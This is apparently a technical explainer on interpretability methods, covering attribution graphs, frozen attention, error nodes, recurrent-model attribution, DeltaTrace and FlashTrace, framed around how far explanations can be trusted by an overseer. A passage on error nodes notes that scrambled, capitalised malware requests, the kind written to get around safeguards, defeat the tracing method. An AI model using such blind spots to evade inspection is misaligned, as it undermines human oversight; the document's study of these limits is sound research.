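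Both scores have since improved for some small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores also rose with conversation length in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, which measured them on 300 conversations of two, four and six turns. The study does not establish why.

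For long prompts, building the full graph and then discarding most of it wastes computation. Ameisen and colleagues offer an adaptive search instead:

1. Start at the output and compute its incoming edges.
2. Estimate which nodes have the most influence, and count every node whose own inputs are still unknown as an error.
3. Compute the incoming edges of the most influential unexplored nodes.
4. Repeat until the search has explored a set number of nodes.

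Tracing also stops when the search budget runs out. The search quickly finds a source that acts through one strong intermediate, but it may never find one that acts through many weak ones. Unexplored nodes count as errors, so the influence left on them is like the unresolved share in the worked example, and anyone who reports the graph should report that influence too. Lindsey and colleagues list building graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

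The diagrams in published case studies are even smaller. Researchers merge features with similar roles into groups and leave out parts they find uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues choose not to measure how much these diagrams explain, so readers cannot infer how complete a diagram is from the completeness of the graph behind it.

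### Which edges survive a change of settings

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned one attribution graph at several thresholds and kept only the edges that survived every time. With three threshold settings, the pruned graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, and all 625 edges in the smallest graph also appeared in the other two. These edges carried 78% of the full graph's influence on the output, compared with 93% for the largest pruned graph.

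That result is weaker than it sounds, because the smallest graph also had exactly 625 edges. The edges shared by all three settings were therefore just those kept by the strictest one. A test with 25 combinations of node and edge thresholds is more informative. Only 180 edges survived all 25, and they accounted for 72% of the influence. One of the combinations was the setting that had left 625 edges, so 445 of those edges must have dropped out under some other combination.

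Edges that appear under some settings but not others also matter. In the run with three settings, 6,214 such edges carried 45% of the influence in the pruned graphs. An overseer who saw only the stable core would miss them. Parekh suggests reporting them as possible alternative routes.

To test whether the stable core matters in the model itself, Parekh disrupted half of the model's internal positions, restored the ones in the core, and measured how far the answer's score recovered. When the disruption set values to zero, restoring the core did better than restoring a matched set of other positions on 17 of 20 prompts. When it used values from other prompts instead, restoring the core did better on 13 of 20, which could be chance. Every setting prunes the same graph, with the same transcoder and frozen attention, so agreement between settings cannot reveal a cause missing from that graph.

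### How well the graphs predict the real model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the change in the model's output. Influence summed over all paths predicted the size of the change better than direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72.

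Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a case in which the longer paths matter. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 (14B) continues with "an". The graph contains features for "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". Across the Qwen-3 models, making such planning features five times as active greatly improved performance on sentences where the model had failed to produce the "an" they called for. When Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed, the same change hurt as often as it helped. A trace limited to direct effects would have left out most of what these features do.

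Interventions can also test whether a graph has the right steps. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column but kept the right tens digit. But when they suppressed the feature for a final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic would give.

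These tests are easier to pass than they appear. With attention frozen, an intervention will almost inevitably confirm a direct edge because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so only the effects further along test the graph. Researchers also tend to change whole groups of features at once, choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and push features to negative multiples of their normal value because switching them off often changes too little.

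A broader comparison applied the same disturbances to the local replacement model and the original and measured how similarly they responded. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew with every layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. Choosing a truncation depth is therefore difficult, because distant causes can be the important ones, but the graph's predictions are least reliable over many layers. A long chain needs to be tested with an intervention at its far end, because confirming each edge separately is not enough.

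### When frozen attention ends the trace

Some causes are missing at every pruning threshold because the graph never included them. The attention pattern is the most important example. A graph shows the information that a head moves from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the source position.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer only to the earlier word "Sally". It leaves out that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time, a cause that older work on induction heads had already explained. In another example, the model is asked what year the Second World War ended and chooses option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Completeness does not measure these omissions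 because it counts only influence through the frozen attention pattern.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover these causes. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is the product of the query at the current position and the key at the position it might attend to. If features i describe the first position and features j the second, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

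score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Here v is the direction that represents a feature, and W_QK is the head's fixed matrix for comparing queries with keys. Each term needs both of its features, much as the drug in Pearl's example needed the aspirin, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. The number of terms also grows fast. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

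The method also has to identify the heads that carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore replace the transcoder features with features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But edges through feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied, and a route between distant layers that took two hops may now take a dozen.

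For "Aunt Sally", the extended graph shows the missing steps. Some heads first carry information from "Aunt" to the next word, where a feature marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the important heads, the model began to predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

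In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to an option that carries a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. The extension let them trace the choice back one more step, but the trace then stopped for a different reason than before.

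Sometimes the choice of attention head is the whole explanation. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to similar features on the word "banana", which doesn't clearly show why they differ. They differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

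A word's attention score does not fully explain how much a head attends to it, because that also depends on the scores of the other words. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The method computes these negative contributions, but a researcher has to find the important ones by hand.

*Every Component Is a Lookup (2026)* deals with part of this problem. It scores a component by how much its contribution to a head's attention scores varies across positions. A component that raises all the attention scores equally doesn't change how the head distributes its attention, so it gets a score of zero. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

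Researchers can also simplify a model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* trained a version of GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. On ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions as the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. The explanation applies to the retrained model, so this helps only if people deploy that version.

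Adoption has been slow. The library by Draye and colleagues still freezes attention, and a survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, still describes fixed attention patterns as part of the method. Exceptions include Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a public tool that builds graphs with separate attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, using components from a team at Fudan University.

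### Tracing attention without a replacement model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from the attention decisions themselves. Their method, ACC++, needs one forward pass and no transcoder. For each decision by a head to attend to a position, it works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream at the current position into the outputs of all earlier heads, feed-forward blocks and embeddings.
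2. Split each output again along the directions to which the head's query-key matrix responds. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to the final attention weight.
4. Remove the strongest candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Do the same for the position that the head attends to, and then repeat the procedure for every attention decision further back.

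ACC++ works with the attention weight after normalisation, so it accounts for competition between positions. An earlier version used a linear approximation and produced much larger graphs. For Gemma-2 (2B) on the indirect object task, the average graph shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

The traces also varied with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, changing the order of the two names changed the circuit, and the same heads received different signals. A circuit averaged over many prompts, like the one found with path patching, can hide such differences. A trace of the specific prompt is more useful to an overseer who has to explain one decision.

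ACC++ closes the gap left by frozen attention more directly than the extended graphs do, but describes the rest of the computation in less detail. Feed-forward blocks appear only as whole components, so the trace can show which block sent a signal but not how the block computed it. The signals are also harder to read in the largest model. In an automatic test, short descriptions fitted 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 (2B). All three models are small by current standards, and the falling share is a reason to doubt that signals in larger models would be as easy to explain.

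### When error nodes end the trace

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, they block the trace almost completely. Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for malware. The graph contains the features that lead to the refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it cannot show what in the request triggered the refusal. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write such text on purpose. The method may therefore fail most often on the inputs that matter most to an overseer.

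Larger transcoders reduce the errors, though with diminishing returns. Matching the model's output more closely does not necessarily make the paths back to the prompt easier to follow. Lindsey and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further so that its replacement model would better match the original's predictions. The mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

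ACC++ avoids this kind of dead end because the outputs of the model's components add up to the residual stream with no error. An analyst can therefore continue the trace, but may not understand every step because some signals have no clear meaning.

### When the cause is a feature that stayed inactive

The third gap is features with zero activation. The formula for an edge gives them outgoing edges of zero, so the graph leaves them out, even if their inactivity explains the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model makes up an answer about someone, part of the cause may be that something suppressed the "can't answer" features. An ordinary attribution graph shows the features that produced the false answer but omits these inactive features, which could have prevented it.

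Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by pairing questions about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with questions about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the inactive features to the graph and trace what had suppressed them.

This works well when the analyst already suspects what is missing. As in path patching, the second prompt determines which causes can appear, and if the pair is poorly chosen, the missing feature is inactive in both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that doesn't require this guess. It would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on. This would still miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because removing either one would leave it off. Lindsey and colleagues list finding important suppressive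 edges as an open question. Until someone solves it, attribution graphs will be more useful for explaining why a model gave an answer than why it failed to refuse.

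## Why do explanations of recurrent models lose early inputs?

Attribution graphs trace a decision back through the layers of a transformer. In a recurrent layer, the trace must also go back through the state one step at a time, and early inputs can disappear from the explanation. Researchers studied this problem in the small recurrent networks of the 2010s.

### One factor for every step

Let h(t) be the state after step t, x(t) the input at that step, and y an output that the model computes from its final state h(T). The chain rule gives the slope of y with respect to an early input:

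∂y/∂x(t) = ∂y/∂h(T) · J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(t+1) · ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

Each J(i) is a Jacobian, a matrix of the slopes of every number in h(i) with respect to every number in h(i−1). There are 50 Jacobians between the final state and an input 50 steps earlier. If each one shrinks a change by 10%, about 0.5% of the change is left at the end. If each one enlarges it by 10%, the change grows 117-fold. The overall slope stays moderate only when the factors by which the Jacobians scale a change stay close to 1.

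Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network (LSTM) to keep them there. It carries a cell state c, which it updates as

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · z(t)

Here z(t) is new content, and the forget gate f(t) and input gate i(t) are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. With the gates held fixed, each Jacobian along the cell is f(t). *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) explains that a forget gate at or near 1 gives every input the same credit, while a plain recurrent network gives more credit to recent inputs. The gate has to be very close to 1, because a gate of 0.99 leaves 37% of the slope after 100 steps, and a gate of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003%.

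### How much a time window captures

Gradient times input, one of the methods that Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compare in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, is the gradient estimate described earlier with a baseline of zero. It multiplies each number in the input by its slope and adds up the products within a time step:

R(t) = Σ_d x_d(t) · ∂y/∂x_d(t)

The total attribution is the sum of R(t) over all time steps. In a linear model with no constant terms and an initial state of zero, this total equals the output.

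The simplest such model is h(t) = a · h(t−1) + x(t), with a between 0 and 1 and the final state as its output. Every Jacobian is a, so an input k steps before the end contributes aᵏ times its value. If every input is 1, the last K inputs contribute

1 + a + a² + … + aᴷ⁻¹ = (1 − aᴷ)/(1 − a)

and a very long sequence contributes 1/(1 − a) in all. A window of K steps therefore captures a share of 1 − aᴷ.

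| Window | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 | a = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 steps | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 steps | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Ten steps explain most of the output in the first model and almost none of it in the third. The state at the edge of the window reveals this difference, which a list of the ten inputs and their relative sizes would not. The final state equals the contributions of the last K inputs plus aᴷ · h(T−K), the unresolved share, which is still attributed to an old state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write the recurrent layers of current language models in the same form, with a product of matrices in place of aᴷ. An analyst who cuts a trace at K steps can therefore compute what the cut left out.

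The shares in the table also depend on the inputs being equal. With a = 0.9, an input of 200 that arrives twenty steps before the end contributes 24 to the output, more than twice as much as all the inputs of 1 combined. The ten-step window then captures 19% of the output instead of 65%.

### When the slope is zero but the input still matters

Gradients can also miss an early input where the output curve is flat, as they missed the change in the earlier ReLU example. Suppose a = 1, so that the state keeps everything. The first input is 10, all later inputs are 0, and the output is y = tanh(h(T)), which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The output is almost exactly 1. The slope of the curve at h = 10 is only about 0.000000008, so gradient times input gives the first input a contribution of about 0.00000008. Yet changing that input to −10 would change the output to almost −1. A longer window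 would not help, because the trace already covers the whole sequence.

An attribution near zero can therefore mean that the model has lost the input, or that the model still uses it but the explanation missed it. We can distinguish these cases with an intervention: replacing the early input, rerunning every later step while letting the state change, and comparing the outputs. If the output changes, the explanation missed a real cause.

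If replacing an early input leaves the output the same, the conclusion is weaker. The replacement may have been too similar to the original, another input may carry the same information, or self-repair may have hidden the effect. The state may also hold information that didn't affect this output but would affect the answer to a different question. Showing that the model has lost an input requires testing several replacements and several questions.

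Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use a related test, which they call Effective Remembrance. They compare the model's next-token probabilities q after the full text with those after only the part from position t onwards:

EffRem(t) = ½ Σ_v |q(v | full text) − q(v | text from t)|

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A score of 0 means that removing the text made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the two predictions have no token in common. On inputs of 8,192 tokens, four times the training length, the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Mamba-2, a recurrent language model, depended strongly on the very first tokens. Here the model gave early inputs too much influence, and its predictions became worse. However, deleting the opening also restarts the model from an empty state, so the score mixes the effect of the restart with that of the missing content. Replacing the opening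 with other text of the same length would avoid this.

### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

The classic evidence that explanations lose early inputs is dated because it comes from small LSTMs, but the experiment's design is still useful. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) generated sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features per step. In one block of steps and features, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only that block could reveal the class. They then trained LSTMs to classify the sequences and measured how much each network's saliency map, the size of the gradient at each input, overlapped with the block.

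| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap for LSTM | Overlap for modified LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The first two rows show the same overlap for different reasons, and readers need the accuracies to tell them apart. When the block was at the start, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so there was no successful use of the block for the saliency map to show. When the block was in the middle, the LSTM classified almost every sequence correctly, so it must have used inputs that the saliency map missed.

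At each step, the modified LSTM in the last column receives a weighted selection of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a direct path back to early inputs. It classified all three datasets perfectly. But it is a different network, so its saliency map does not directly explain the original network's decisions.

A test on brain scans came closer to explaining the original LSTM. Volunteers performed a task and then rested, and the networks had to identify the task. The rest period held no useful information, since networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's saliency map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing those inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest by the modified network's map lowered it by 6%. The original LSTM had therefore relied on earlier inputs that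 its own gradients ranked too low.

Two years later, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) tried to fix the gradients by changing how the network learns. During training, the method repeatedly masks the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its prediction changes. This pushes the network to give small gradients only to inputs it does not need. On sequences with early, middle and late blocks, the bias towards recent steps disappeared.

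The improvement did not carry over well to a broader set of ten synthetic datasets. There, the LSTM's plain gradients identified informative inputs less precisely than a random ranking, by 0.113 before the change and 0.119 after it. Integrated gradients improved but were still worse than random, by 0.024 instead of 0.083. The method also needs twice the memory and, in an image experiment, took about three times as long per pass through the data. Like the modified LSTM, it can only make future models easier to explain, and cannot help explain a decision that a deployed model has already made.

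### Why a short training window does not limit memory

Training involves the same product of Jacobians, and it also needs more memory as sequences get longer, because computing the gradient requires the values from every step. Truncated backpropagation through time splits the sequence into chunks of K steps. Each chunk starts from the final state of the previous one, so information can flow forward through the whole sequence, but the gradient stops at the chunk boundary and therefore flows back at most K steps.

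A model trained this way can still carry information much further than K steps, because it applies the same update rule at every step and nothing clears the state between chunks. If a forget gate learns to stay near 1 for 100 steps, it may well stay there for the next 1,000. But the model cannot learn directly from an error in the third chunk to store something in the first. It can learn to store that information only if doing so reduces error within a single chunk, or as a by-product of learning something else that does.

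Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training Mamba-2 models on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, but started each one from the final state of an unrelated sequence. After 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, the models kept predicting well up to 128,000 tokens. Truncated backpropagation gave similar results in a shorter comparison. Because a model could predict well using only recent text, a separate test of long memory required finding a five-digit number hidden in a long text. A version with 780 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048-token sequences with artificial starting states, did this perfectly at 256,000 tokens.

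A training window is therefore a poor guide to how far back an explanation should go. An analyst who computes attributions with the training code will get exactly zero for every input before the last chunk boundary, even if the model relied on it. In the earlier example, with a = 0.99 and ten-step chunks, the inputs assigned zero would account for at least 90% of the output.

### Methods that choose their window openly

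Some methods avoid gradients and make the time limit an explicit setting. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, explain recurrent models with Shapley values, which credit each event with the average change it makes when added to every possible combination of the other events. A sequence of n events has 2ⁿ combinations, too many for a long history. TimeSHAP therefore first decides which old events to treat as one:

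1. Split the sequence into an older block and a recent block, starting with only the latest event in the recent block.
2. Compute the joint contribution of the older block, which takes only four combinations.
3. If its size is below a tolerance, keep the older block as a single group. Otherwise, move one more event into the recent block and repeat.

The old events stay in the explanation with a joint score, so a reader can see how much remains unresolved. But the tolerance applies to their net contribution, so two important old events with opposite effects can cancel out and end the search.

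Bento and colleagues applied this to a model that detects when criminals have taken over a bank account. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence shrank from about 139 events to 14. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score and earlier events for 59%. Events more than five steps back contributed almost nothing on average, but in a significant number of sequences, events up to twenty steps back contributed a lot. In one sequence of 286 events, the flagged transaction contributed 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A fraud analyst who saw only an explanation of the flagged transaction would have missed how the takeover began.

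Delays also cause trouble for methods that remove one input at a time. If a patient's blood pressure stays high for three hours, deleting the first reading changes little, because the next two carry the same information. WinIT, which Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) present in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, compares two removals instead. To score a reading at time a for a prediction at time b, it computes

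I(a, b) = i(a…b) − i(a+1…b)

where i(a…b) is the change in the prediction when plausible generated values replace all readings of that measurement from a to b. The difference isolates what the reading at a adds. WinIT then averages these scores over predictions in a window of N steps, beginning with the one at time a.

Leung and colleagues tested this on data where the correct label changes two steps after a spike. WinIT scored 0.996 out of 1 at identifying the spike. A method that measures each input's effect only on the prediction at the same step scored 0.803 without the delay and 0.002 with it. WinIT's performance rose until the window covered three steps, the current one and the two of the delay, and then levelled off. On intensive-care records, where the true delay was unknown, performance also levelled off as the window grew. This suggests widening the window until the result stops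 changing. However, a plateau cannot rule out a cause with a much longer delay, and WinIT does not choose the window automatically.

### Sharing out the output instead of following slopes

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output's score among the values that produced it, then repeats this for each earlier layer or time step. Its central rule, conservation, is that each layer passes back as much relevance as it received. For LSTMs, Arras and colleagues use three main rules. A weighted sum passes relevance to its inputs in proportion to what each added. A squashing function such as tanh passes it back unchanged. When a gate multiplies a signal, the signal gets all the relevance and the gate gets none.

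If a cell holds 10, of which 8 came from its previous state and 2 from new content, the previous state receives 80% of the relevance. In the saturated example, the tanh passes back the full output of 1, and all of it reaches the first input. In the linear recurrence, the method gives the same shares as gradient times input, because the decay there is part of the model and a faithful explanation has to show it.

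Gradient-based attributions can also work in LSTMs. In Arras and colleagues' comparison of methods, tiny LSTMs had to add two numbers within a sequence of 13 or 14 steps. Gradient times input recovered both numbers as well as relevance propagation did, while the plain gradient performed poorly. The sequences were short and the task was close to linear, so this shows only that repeated steps need not ruin an attribution when the model mostly does addition.

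Mamba models need further rules because the matrices that update and read the state depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, show that this dependence makes gradient times input violate conservation. The clearest case is a gate that multiplies two quantities which both depend linearly on the same input. The product is quadratic in the input, so gradient times input assigns twice the actual output. MambaLRP removes the doubling by treating half of this product as a constant. It also treats the state's update and readout matrices as constants, then applies gradient times input.

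To test the result, they removed words in order of relevance and measured how the prediction changed. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model on film reviews, gradient times input scored −0.106, the same as a random ranking, and MambaLRP scored 1.248. In a smaller model, dropping the rule for the state lowered MambaLRP's score from 1.978 to 0.577, so most of the gain came from correcting the path through time. In documents of up to 8,192 tokens, most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others were spread throughout the text.

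Both sets of rules have a limitation similar to that of frozen attention. A word that makes the model keep or discard earlier information acts through a gate or an update matrix, and the rules hold these fixed or give them no credit. As a result, they can identify the information the model kept but may miss the instruction that made the model keep it.

### Tracing the difference between two runs

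DeltaTrace (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) lets the gates and attention weights change too. The model computes the log-probability of a response it has already generated, once with the original prompt and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the prompt tokens under study. DeltaTrace divides the difference, ΔF, among the replaced tokens, giving positive shares to tokens that supported the response and negative shares to tokens that opposed it.

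DeltaTrace replaces the slope at one point with the secant slope between the two runs, which is the change in a value's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, the slope at an input of 10 is almost zero, but if the reference input is 0, the secant slope is (1 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.1. Multiplying this by the input change of 10 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

Products need one more rule, because both factors may change. For an attention weight P and a value V, DeltaTrace uses

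ΔY = P̄ · ΔV + ΔP · V̄

where the bars mark averages of the two runs. If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.2 to 2.4. The change in value gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 of this, and the change in weight gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which add up to the measured 2.2. The equal split of the joint effect is a convention. As with the drug and the aspirin, neither factor could have produced that part alone.

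At every operation, the inputs' contributions add up to the output's contribution. Replacing each node with its parents until only prompt tokens remain therefore does not change the total, so the token contributions sum to ΔF.

The same procedure works in Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in Qwen3.5. Its state is a matrix S that stores values under keys, somewhat like a dictionary. At each step the layer updates and reads it as follows:

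u(t) = β(t) · (v(t) − α(t) · S(t−1)ᵀ k(t))

S(t) = α(t) · S(t−1) + k(t) · u(t)ᵀ

o(t) = S(t)ᵀ q(t)

The gate α sets how much of the old memory stays. The layer looks up what that memory holds under the new key k, compares it with the new value v, and writes a correction u whose size depends on a second gate, β. It then reads the memory with the query q to produce the output o. Going backwards, DeltaTrace combines the slopes from the current readout with those from later memory states and passes them to the previous memory, the key, the value and both gates. An early token can therefore get credit both for information it wrote and for its influence on what the layer kept. The program works in chunks of 64 tokens to save computer memory, but the slopes cross every chunk boundary, so chunking does not cut the trace, unlike in truncated backpropagation.

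Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, using Qwen3-8B, which has only attention layers, and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. They mainly compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces importance recursively through a model's written reasoning. In the table, "evidence found" is the share of annotated evidence that appears in the top-ranked part of the input. For HotpotQA, it is instead the share of questions with every supporting fact found. For the deletion score, they masked the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how much of the response's score remained, so lower is better.

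| Task and measure | Qwen3-8B: FlashTrace | Qwen3-8B: DeltaTrace | Qwen3.5-9B: FlashTrace | Qwen3.5-9B: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve two values of one key, evidence found | 53.5% | 77.8% | 60.5% | 83.5% |
| Retrieve values for eight keys, evidence found | 7.7% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| HotpotQA, all evidence found | 75.0% | 85.4% | 58.3% | 95.8% |
| Mathematics problems, deletion score | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
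| Retrieve values for eight keys, deletion score | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |

DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence than FlashTrace on every task with annotations, in both models. It had a better deletion score on 10 of the 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B and on 9 with Qwen3.5-9B. Its deletion score was worse in both models when the prompt asked for the values of two, four or eight keys. On those tasks, removing its top-ranked tokens lowered the response's score more slowly than removing FlashTrace's, even though DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence. Apparently, the response's probability does not always depend most on the sentences that people mark as evidence.

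The deletion test also favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because it masks words with the same token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. A correct total does not show that each token's share is correct, since assigning all of ΔF to one arbitrary token would give the same total. Both runs score the same written response, so the result does not show what the model would have written without the masked tokens.

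Liang and colleagues report averages for each task, not results by distance, so the gains on Qwen3.5-9B do not yet show how well DeltaTrace recovers the earliest inputs. A direct test, based on the 2019 block experiment, would place the decisive fact early, midway or late in a long prompt, replace it to confirm that the model still uses it, and check whether its attribution falls with distance when its measured effect does not.

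## Why does credit stop at the model's own reasoning instead of reaching the prompt?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt gives a train's departure time as 14:10 and the trip length as 50 minutes. The model writes "Departure 14:10, plus 50 minutes is 15:00" and then only has to copy "15:00" from its own reasoning to produce the answer. A one-hop attribution therefore credits the reasoning and gives the prompt almost nothing, even though the reasoning took the departure time from the prompt.

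In this example the prompt has a small direct effect on the answer but a large total effect. Deleting "14:10" from the prompt while leaving the reasoning in place barely changes the answer, because the reasoning still contains the time. But if the prompt had given another time, the model would have written different reasoning and reached a different answer.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that reasoning tokens absorb the credit. They illustrate this with one example, which can't show how large the effect usually is. In it, Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a text, and the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. They also ranked the prompt tokens on their own. The top tenth contained 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10%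 when it reasoned first. A random ranking would put 10% there on average, so the little credit that still reached the prompt no longer identified the right words.

Common practice makes the problem worse by discarding the scores that lead back through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe the usual procedure, which scores all earlier tokens for each word of the output, sets the scores of model-written tokens to zero, and adds up the rest. Their method, CAGE, keeps the discarded scores as edges between sentences and adds up all paths to the prompt. In tests on four models, its average gains over the usual procedure reached 40%.

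### How FlashTrace passes credit back

The obvious remedy is to trace the reasoning tokens to their own causes, but most methods explain one token at a time, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would need 5,000 attributions. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explains a whole span of tokens at once.

It scores a contribution z to a vector y by how much smaller y would be without it:

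score(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), taking z away shrinks y from 4 to 2, so z scores 2. For a span, FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all the tokens in it, and adds up what each earlier token contributed to them. An attention head sends the same information vⱼ from token j to every later position i, and only the weight αᵢⱼ differs. Therefore

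Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The program can add up the weights, which are single numbers, and process the long vector vⱼ only once. For a span of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, while IFR, the most efficient of the other methods, took over 38 minutes, more than 130 times as long.

The trace then works backwards in passes:

1. Attribute the final answer to all earlier tokens. Some of the credit, w(0), goes to prompt tokens, and a share ρ₀ goes to the reasoning.
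2. Make the reasoning the new target, weight each of its tokens by the credit it has just received, and attribute this target to the tokens before it.
3. Repeat this K times and add up the credit that reaches the prompt:

w = w(0) + ρ₀ · w(1) + ρ₀ρ₁ · w(2) + …

The unresolved share of the credit is the product of the shares that go to the reasoning in each pass, ρ₀ρ₁…ρ_K. Pan and colleagues set K to 1, which gives a truncation depth of two hops. If 90% of the credit went to the reasoning in both passes, 81% would be unresolved. The true figure is probably lower, because in their tests the reasoning received a smaller share in the second pass.

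FlashTrace treats attention weights as fixed, so, like attribution graphs and unlike DeltaTrace, it cannot credit a word for directing attention to other words. Pan and colleagues therefore describe their score as measuring how much of a token's information reaches the target, and they use separate tests to check whether it predicts causal effects.

### How deletion and insertion tests work

The true causes of most outputs are unknown, so researchers test whether the model's top-ranked tokens affect its output. A deletion test masks the highest-ranked prompt tokens first, usually 5% at a time, and measures after each step how likely the model is to produce its original response. An insertion test starts with all prompt tokens masked and restores the highest-ranked ones first. If the ranking is good, this likelihood falls quickly during deletion and recovers quickly during insertion.

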